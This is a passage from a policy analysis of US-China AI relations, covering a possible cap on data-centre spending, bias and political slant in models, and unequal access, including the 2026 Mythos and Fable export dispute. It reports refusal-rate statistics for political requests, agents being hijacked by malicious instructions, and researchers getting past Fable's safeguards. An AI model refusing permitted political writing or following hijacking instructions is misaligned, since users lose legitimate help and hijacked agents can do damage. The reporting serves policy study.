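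*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in June, estimated that the biggest US technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP, and that the worldwide total would be almost $1 trillion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) adds up the four largest companies' guidance to investors and shows that planned spending has grown since the start of the year.

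| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

These totals include more than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies.

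Chinese companies spend far less, though the figures are patchy. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as in China, according to *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025). That comparison leaves out state money, which matters more in China. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of Brookings cites a 2025 report that Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, would exceed its existing three-year plan to spend $50 billion on AI. Between January and October, the four American companies raised their spending plans for 2026 alone by more than $50 billion.

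Local governments and companies new to AI rushed to build data centres in China in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese news outlets reported in early 2025 that as much as 80% of the new capacity was unused. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Growing demand may have absorbed some of the surplus since then. The overbuilding came largely from provinces copying each other, and Beijing can stop it by refusing permits, without any promise from Washington.

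### Will the data centres pay for themselves?

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers what would happen if Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle spent between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. A 10% return on $9 trillion would be $900 billion a year in profit after energy and depreciation. Ferguson thinks this would take $2.7 trillion of annual revenue, assuming a third of revenue is profit. For $4 trillion of spending, the same calculation gives $1.2 trillion of annual revenue.

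Investors have begun to worry too. In late October, fears about AI spending helped to cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after publishing its results, and that Amazon's shares fell by about 7% and Meta's by about 10% after theirs. It adds that the companies are borrowing more to pay for construction.

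Falling share prices could restrain spending on data centres without a treaty, though they don't prove that the spending is wasteful. There was little sign of such restraint by the end of October. Of the four companies in the table, only Microsoft had cut its planned spending since July, by $5 billion, and Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries from suppliers.

### Where the contest model fails

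The model counts only the prize as a return on spending, but data centres also earn money from customers. Suppose customers pay back 60 cents of every dollar spent. Racing then costs each side only 40 cents on the dollar, so each spends 625 instead of 250, gets 375 back and still loses 250. Spending is two and a half times as high but the waste is the same, so a total such as $670 billion doesn't show how much of the spending cancels out.

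Private companies also do most of the spending, and they compete with each other at home. If four American companies and one Chinese company compete for a prize of 1,000, each spends 160 in equilibrium, for an American total of 640. If the Chinese company drops out, each American company spends about 188, for a total of 750. A promise from Beijing would not reduce this competition among American companies. Washington would have to limit their spending itself, and China matters mainly because Washington might refuse to do so while Chinese companies kept building.

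The two sides are also unequal, partly because export controls make good chips harder to get in China. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 to either side and a dollar buys four times as much computing in the United States as in China. Each side then spends 160 and the United States has an 80% chance of winning, so after spending it can expect 640 and China 40. If both halve their spending, each gains another 80. But if the deal gives both the same amount of computing, the odds become even and the United States can't expect more than 500, so it would accept a proportional cut but reject an equal ceiling. China might reject the proportional cut if it expected to catch up.

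### Who has proposed a limit?

No government appears to have proposed that the United States and China jointly limit spending on compute. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Center for American Progress proposed five deliverables for those talks, none of which concerned spending. The Center's report says that control of AI needs "not semiconductors, energy, or capital, but rather time".

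American policy favours building more AI infrastructure. Ferguson notes that the White House asked Congress in March to speed up permits for it while protecting households from higher electricity bills. In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a Continuations blog post, proposes a US-China limit on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each country can build. It describes the current race as "capital-destroying" and argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so every laboratory would gain if all of them slowed down and let revenue catch up. The post concedes that a slowdown would probably cause share prices to fall, but prefers a managed fall now to a worse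 one after companies have borrowed more. Share prices have since fallen without any agreement, and companies are still borrowing.

Ferguson also wants the two countries to negotiate arms control for AI, but would limit the release and spread of dangerous models, not the building of data centres.

### How much time a cap could buy

A cap on new computing capacity might slow automated research more than its supporters' financial arguments suggest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that already have AI able to automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, they need 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that halves the share of its compute used for research still gets there in 22.1 months, because Gan assumes that its total compute doubles every six months. If compute stopped growing at the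 start and the laboratory did not cut its research share, Gan's equations would give about 32 months.

These numbers come from a scenario, not a forecast, but they support Continuations' claim that even a crude limit on construction could significantly delay recursive self-improvement. A cap would also help any separate agreement to pause. In Gan's model of a pause, the time available to respond to cheating shrinks steadily as compute grows, and a cap would slow the decline.

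AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 by holding back progress in algorithms, while companies keep building data centres. One commenter on the plan preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and guessed that these alone might provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. Another noted that a breakthrough in algorithms would have a bigger effect in a world full of data centres, which is a good argument for limiting chips as a precaution. But even a strict cap would give little protection if researchers found a method that ran on modest hardware, as a third commenter feared.

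A spending cap needs less intrusive checks than the MIRI treaty, which restricts what owners can train on their chips. The cap restricts how many chips they have, so inspectors don't have to know what each chip is doing. Continuations notes that gigawatt data centres are visible from space and proposes counting them much as nuclear inspectors count declared sites, with chip tracking as a second check.

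### Caps, taxes, disclosure and financial talks

The cap in this table is Continuations' proposal. The tax, disclosure and financial talks are illustrations of other steps the two governments could take.

| Measure | What each government would do | Effect on the contest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cap | Refuse permits above an agreed number of gigawatts | Limits it directly | Better chips and building abroad |
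| Tax | Charge companies for the compute they add | Makes racing more expensive | Governments can hand the money back |
| Disclosure | Publish planned data centres and chip orders | Little by itself | Plans change |
| Financial-stability talks | Compare risky lending and prepare for a crash | None | Construction continues |

Who gains from a cap would depend on what it measures. Ferguson points out that China leads in electricity generation and in how fast it can build data centres, while the United States leads in chips. A cap in gigawatts would restrict China where it is strong, and American companies could get more computing from the same power. A cap on total computing would take away the American advantage. It would also bring the chip gap into the negotiations, although Stanciuc reported that officials kept export controls out of the September talks.

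A cap set in gigawatts would also weaken over time. If chips did 30% more work per watt each year, the same power would deliver 2.2 times as much computing after three years. The governments would have to lower the cap or count chips as well.

Companies could also build data centres abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States. Continuations proposes letting other countries build more than the United States and China, to serve their own people. An American company could use that allowance unless the cap applied to all the compute it owned or rented, in any country.

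A tax would let companies decide which data centres were worth building. In the basic contest, a 100% tax on both sides cuts each side's real spending from 250 to 125. Each side also pays 125 in tax, which its government can spend on something useful. But each government would be tempted to return the money through cheap loans or electricity. If Washington secretly refunded the tax while Beijing kept it, the American side would spend 222 and the Chinese side 111, and the American chance of winning would rise to two in three. The United States would net 444 and China 222, compared with 375 each if both kept the tax. To detect the refund, inspectors would have to search budgets and bank loans, which is probably harder than finding a data centre.

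Disclosure is easier to agree on, but wouldn't necessarily reduce spending. In the contest model, overestimating a rival slightly lowers a side's spending. A side that expects its rival to spend 400 does best to spend about 232, compared with the 250 it would spend against an equal. Real politicians may well respond to a high estimate of their rival's spending by spending more, in which case accurate figures could help. Disclosure would be more useful as preparation for a cap, since the two governments need to know how much capacity exists before they can agree how much to add. American companies already report their spending every quarter, so the new information would come mostly from China.

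Financial-stability talks would deal with losses that spread from one country's markets to the other's. Officials could compare how much banks and bond funds have lent to data centre builders, and decide whom to call if a large borrower failed. Mustafa Suleyman argued in 2023 for an international "technoprudential" regime for AI, which Ferguson compares to existing regimes for financial instability and climate change. Bessent and He are economic officials, so these talks would suit them better than a discussion of escaped agents. The talks would make a crash less damaging, but they would not stop either side from building too much.

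NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach, arguing that "count-and-cap" arms control doesn't suit a general-purpose technology and that China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. The argument about China works against a one-sided slowdown, but less well against a cap that binds both countries and that inspectors can check. The argument about general-purpose technology is more serious, because limiting data centres, unlike limiting missiles, might deprive customers of services.

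### The case for building more

Customers are paying for a lot of this compute. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September, according to InternetUA. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller 2026) reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet too. Some of this money comes from AI companies that are spending investors' funds, so the revenue overstates what ordinary customers would pay. Still, this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses can't use the compute that already exists.

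Delays are also expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a typical 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A joint delay might cost owners less, because compute would be scarcer and they could charge customers more for what they already had. Existing owners would gain the most from a cap on new construction, and Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

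Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of China, but they say this requires a shift in relative progress rather than faster building overall. In the contest model, when relative progress is what matters, both sides could spend less and keep the same odds. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to improve democracies' odds, and a proportional cap would leave those odds unchanged.

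More compute can make AI safer as well. Safety research uses the same chips as research on new abilities, and a laboratory short of chips may cut the safety work first. A company that thought the next model would decide the race could also respond to a cap by moving chips from customers to research, so hospitals and small businesses would run short of compute before the race slowed down. To prevent that, the governments would have to set a separate limit on compute for research and training, and inspectors would again need to know how companies were using their chips.

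## Bias: what two opposed political systems could agree on

The US and China could work on bias without capping data centres or sending inspectors into them. Sharing a test for unfair lending would also reveal little that could help a rival build a weapon. But "bias" covers several different faults, and only some of them suit joint work.

### Error rates, individuals and politics

A model has unequal error rates if it makes the same mistake more often with one group of people than with another. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Two groups of 1,000 people apply, and 800 people in each group would repay.

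| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 760 | 720 |
| Would repay, refused | 40 | 80 |
| Would default, refused | 140 | 180 |
| Would default, approved | 60 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% |
| Creditworthy applicants wrongly refused | 5% | 10% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but a creditworthy person in group B is twice as likely to be refused. A bank that published only the overall accuracy would hide this.

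A model can also be unfair to one person. If two applicants have the same income and debts, the model might still refuse one because of her neighbourhood. Comparing error rates between groups can miss this, since unfair refusals in one group may balance those in the other.

Political slant is a separate kind of bias, in which a model might favour one side's account of events, or refuse to criticise one government while criticising others. People often disagree about the right answers to political questions, so there may be no agreed way to count a model's errors.

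### What the rules require

Article 4 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires companies to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. It also requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image, as Pan and Xu recount in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The technical standard that Chinese companies test against lists 31 risks, of which nine concern discriminatory content and eight concern those values. The tests cover what a model writes, so a model could pass them and still wrongly refuse loans to some groups more often than others. A 2021 Chinese privacy law lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects them.

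The US government has no comparable law on AI. It sets conditions for the models it buys, but companies can still sell slanted models to other customers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, puts Trump's July 2025 order into practice. It requires "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. Vendors must give agencies enough information to judge whether a model complies, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors Utilizing* (2025).

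US federal policy has moved away from regulating unequal outcomes. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate.

Some states do regulate such outcomes. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or job applicants. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but repealed that duty before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, starts on 1 January 2027 and covers only automated tools used for "consequential decisions", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It relies on disclosure and consumer rights, including explanations of AI-assisted decisions, and bars developers and users from shifting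 responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the new law also drops a requirement for risk management programmes.

The federal government is still trying to override state laws of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge them. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. At the end of November, no new statute backed either effort. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas but leave in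 place general laws and rules for businesses that use AI, so most state rules on biased lending or hiring would probably remain.

American negotiators couldn't easily promise Beijing a national rule against discriminatory outcomes, because the federal government is fighting the states that have tried to write such rules. The two legal systems are closer on individual decisions, since both China and Colorado give people a right to an explanation.

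### How Chinese models answer political questions

In September 2025, the US government agency NIST tested how often AI models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's misleading narratives. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many. The testers asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated the narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

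On a later test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. These scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones because the later test had more questions. Both tests also check for only one government's narratives, so a model wouldn't be penalized for repeating misleading claims from Washington.

Pan and Xu's independent study found a similar pattern. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, and asked each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the non-Chinese models refused less than 3% of the time. Some Chinese models gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who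 worked on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology doesn't explain it. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was also the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. Both findings fit the idea that regulation causes the refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changes one feature of a request at a time. Chinese models refused more often when an activity was set in China than when it was set in a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests that could mobilise people, even for a peaceful event in support of the government. A test for pro-government opinions alone would miss this.

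### American models have a slant too

American models give answers more favourable to China's government when people ask in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions that weren't about China. When an AI judge compared answers from four OpenAI and Anthropic models, the figures ranged from 68.8% to 88.2%.

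Training data is the likely cause. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training set shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. When they trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. State media can therefore influence an American company's model without any Chinese official giving the company an order.

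The researchers ran these audits in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. An audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries found that the less free a country's media, the more the model's answers in that country's language favoured those in power, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*.

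American models may also apply foreign speech laws to people who live elsewhere. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta's independent Oversight Board tested ten models, most of them American. The requests, sent from Australia, were for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Trump. Two of the ten models, however, refused none of the requests for political material.

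Washington's neutrality rule is aimed more at left-right bias in American politics. In a 2025 experiment by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. Claude scored 94% for even-handedness, but on a test made by its developer, Anthropic.

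### Why one score is not enough

The newest comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), found less uniform behaviour. Ozerov put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. Some Chinese models criticised Beijing, and most of the recent ones rarely refused to answer. They showed their slant more often by endorsing official positions than by refusing. Models were generally less favourable to China when told that an American company was using them, or when run as coding agents. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what the tester expected.

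People who build on open-weight models can change the slant as well. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose output denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. Developers trained a second model on the first one's outputs, and the second model's output stated that the evidence showed the camps existed.

A single score for "Chinese models" therefore means little without the version, language, setting and question format. The score also depends on who defines slant. One of Ozerov's criteria for a pro-China answer is that it describes the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. This definition is clear, but Beijing would not accept it.

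### What the two countries could share

Wrong refusals are hard to measure because a bank doesn't see whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so methods for measuring them are a good place to start. A bank could find out by lending to a random tenth of the people the model refuses. In the example above, that would mean 18 loans in group A and 26 in group B, far too few to show the gap reliably. With 10,000 applicants from each group, it would mean 180 and 260 loans, which would usually be enough. Most of these borrowers would default, so banks would welcome a cheaper method from either country.

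The two countries could agree on how to measure a gap between groups without agreeing on how large a gap to allow. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and 800 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 500 of 1,000 in the other. If the model wrongly refuses 10% of applicants who would repay and wrongly approves 20% of those who wouldn't in both groups, about 95% of approved borrowers in the first group will repay, compared with 82% in the second. To make approved borrowers equally likely to repay in both groups, the bank would have to accept unequal error rates. Each government can decide for itself whether to make that trade-off.

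Test sets in under-served languages would help both American and Chinese companies, which sell in many of the same countries. A simple test could check whether a model gives a country's childhood vaccination schedule correctly in that country's language, since health ministries publish the answers. If a model got 95% right in English and 70% in Khmer, its developer would know what to fix. Uyghur and Tibetan need such tests too, but the Chinese government would probably treat any American interest in them as political.

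A technical standard could specify what a published test result must include, such as the model's version, the languages tested, the number of questions and the error rate for each group. American and Chinese engineers already meet in international standards bodies. New York City set a modest precedent for disclosure in 2023, when it began requiring employers who use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits of how often the tools select people of each sex and race. These audits compare selection rates, so they don't show how many good candidates a tool rejected.

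Both countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, so researchers would have to compare their methods on invented loan applicants instead of real ones. Invented applicants still work well for one test of individual fairness, in which researchers change only an applicant's name or neighbourhood and see whether the decision changes.

### Why political content would stay out

The two countries co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, so they can agree on general language, but they would disagree on specific test questions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. An answer affirming that claim meets OMB's demand for historical accuracy, but it could get a Chinese chatbot company in serious trouble with its regulator. Better measurement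 can't settle this disagreement, because each government would count as a fault the answer the other considers correct.

Washington also uses its tests to argue against buying Chinese models. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Chinese officials could answer that the American neutrality rule is political too, since Trump's order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Washington has little to offer in return, because constitutional protection of free speech leaves it little power over the opinions private companies' models express.

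### Does bias belong in the talks?

Supporters can say that bias would give the two sides a project they could finish. Camp and Bachman list it as a subject for joint work. Specialists would get used to explaining their tests to each other on a subject where leaks do little harm, and they would face some of the same statistical problems as people who test whether models escape from sandboxes. Zuckerman, in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, argues that slanted models deserve attention however likely AI is to wipe out humanity, because they could damage informed democracy. That is a good reason for American companies to clean up their training data, but not to negotiate with Beijing, whose state media are part of the problem.

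The main objection is that bias would crowd out graver risks. The September agreement provided for only one further exchange by the end of November, and Bessent and He also have to deal with trade, so discussing loan models would leave them less time for escaped agents. A joint declaration against bias could also become an excuse for inaction, which Kimmel sees as a danger of talks generally. Specialists' time is less of a problem, since mostly different people audit lending and test sandboxes.

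Bias is easier to discuss than loss of control when it means error rates, but not when it means political slant. Each government wants models to say things that the other objects to, while neither wants its AI systems to escape. Agent hijacking, which NIST's DeepSeek report also covers, would be a better subject for the official talks than slant. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Beijing has no political reason to defend that fault, and a hijacked agent can do damage in either country.

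Joint work on error rates and language tests is worthwhile, but statisticians and standards committees can do it without ministers. The SI Dialogue could then spend its few meetings on dangers that cross borders.

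## Unequal access and shared development

Standards committees can compare tests for biased loan models without much help from ministers. Reducing unequal access depends far more on the American and Chinese governments, because their countries' companies own most of the world's AI chips and build the strongest models. Unequal access also covers two very different problems. Malawi is short of electricity, money and models that work well in Chichewa, its most widely spoken language, while the United States withholds American chips and models from China. Helping Malawi would not weaken either power against the other, so the United States and China could cooperate on that more easily than on access to each other's models.

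### Who has the chips, and who uses the models

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. China's share looks smaller on other measures. The European Union had less than 5%, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major working clusters in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

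| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| What companies owned at the end of 2025 | 71% for five American companies | just over 5% |

The second row and the figure for the five American companies come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the figure for Chinese companies comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The figure for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate make up about a third of China's compute. The first two rows leave between 10% and 18% for the world's other 6.5 billion people.

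A country doesn't need most of the world's chips to use AI widely. In early 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Usage was 27.5% in the Global North (broadly, richer countries) and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap was growing. An earlier edition, *AI Diffusion Report*, estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics for using AI: electricity, an internet connection and computing.

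Price also affects access. Anthropic charges $50 for a million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) from Fable 5, while DeepSeek charges $0.87 for the same amount from its V4-Pro model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A teacher in Malawi who used that much of Fable's output in a month would pay about as much as the country's monthly GDP per person. Fable is the stronger model, but the teacher would seldom need its extra capability to plan lessons.

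Language is a separate barrier. Microsoft found that people in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, use AI less than the countries' income and internet access would predict. Microsoft also credits AI's better performance in Asian languages for part of the rapid growth in AI use in Asia, where South Korea, Thailand and Japan gained most.

### What the two UN resolutions committed them to

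On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on cooperation in building AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both resolutions passed without a vote and cover only civilian AI.

The American text encourages states to help developing countries gain access to AI, and calls on states not to use systems that can't comply with human rights law. The Chinese text focuses on training, shared knowledge and infrastructure. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can cite against American export controls.

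General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so co-sponsoring them created no legal duty. Neither text sets an amount of money or compute, a deadline, or a way to check what anyone has done. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) cites the mutual support as evidence that the two sides can work together constructively, and warns against an "AI iron curtain". American and Chinese diplomats have rarely agreed on texts about AI, and the support shows that they could do so on access. But it required very little of either government, and Washington kept its chip controls throughout.

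### Open weights from China, packages from the United States

Each country now makes its own offer to the rest of the world. China's main offer is its open-weight models. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* describes how China presents them as a global public good. In September 2024, Beijing also promised ten training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The American offer is a package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Under an order that Trump signed in July 2025, companies can team up to sell this package to a foreign buyer, and the US government can help with loans and guarantees.

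| | Chinese open-weight models | American packages |
|---|---|---|
| What the country gets | Weights it can run and modify, and some training | A complete system with support |
| What it still needs | Chips, electricity and engineers | Money, and American permission |
| If relations turn bad | It keeps the weights but may lose updates | It could lose hosted models at once |

A free model can still be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s, which would have cost about $1.1 million in 2025. A university in Malawi would probably rent access from a hosting company or download a much smaller model.

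The American packages seem likely to reach countries that already use AI heavily. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions US-backed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, both among the top three countries in Microsoft's earlier ranking of AI use. Washington also courts allies through Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, while Beijing promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization.

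Both offers also serve the interests of those making them. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models strengthen Chinese industry by spreading AI through factories, logistics and robotics. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that these models are a hedge against American chip restrictions and widen the market for Chinese chips.

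Beijing could therefore become less generous if its interests changed. In July, the American think tank FDD (2026) described reported meetings between China's Commerce Ministry and leading AI companies about export controls on closed and open models. The ministry was considering simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. Countries that had already downloaded the weights would keep them but might not get the next version.

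### What a joint programme could add

A joint programme could start with a small pool of compute. As a hypothetical example, suppose the US and Chinese governments each supply 5,000 H100s to run open-weight models for public services in poor countries. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token needs about 80 billion operations per token. If each chip delivers 10^14 useful operations a second, it produces 1,250 tokens a second, and all 10,000 chips produce about a trillion a day. That would give 100 million people around 10,000 tokens each a day, if they spread their use evenly over the day.

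The pool would hold less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Neither government would lose much of its lead by giving up so few chips, but people without electricity or an internet connection would still get nothing.

Each country could do half of this alone, so the case for a joint programme depends on what they share. Shared safety tests would help most. A health ministry can't easily judge whether a model gives dangerous advice in Khmer, but it could use a test that both American and Chinese specialists had checked. It could also ask an American and a Chinese model the same question and have a nurse review any disagreement.

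The pool's chips would be better kept at two sites, one run by each country. Putting American chips under Chinese technicians would run into export controls, and if a single site depended on both governments, either could close it during a dispute over Taiwan. With two sites, users would still have half the service if one government closed its own. Competition has also given poor countries cheap models, and a programme that divided the market between the two powers could end that.

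### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

The United States and China began to quarrel openly in 2026 over access to each other's models. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

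A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff for access to an AI model at a Track II meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. The request alarmed the White House National Security Council, and American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report.

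The next restriction also applied to US allies. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreigner, including its foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

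Chatham House recounts that the European Union won an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Washington lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that Washington still restricted Mythos 5. In both accounts, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

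Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said the order was meant to protect critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries from cyberattack (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). That is a good reason to limit access to a model unusually good at hacking. But the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify some software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese laboratory.

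Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The lack of such a process gave Chinese laboratories a selling point abroad. Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, argues that they could now claim to be more reliable as well as cheaper.

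Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that Chinese officials instead feared the United States would turn Mythos into a cyber weapon. The fear was plausible, since Chatham House notes that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use the model against adversaries. A copy of Mythos that a Chinese bank could use to repair its software could also help a Chinese intelligence service break into American banks.

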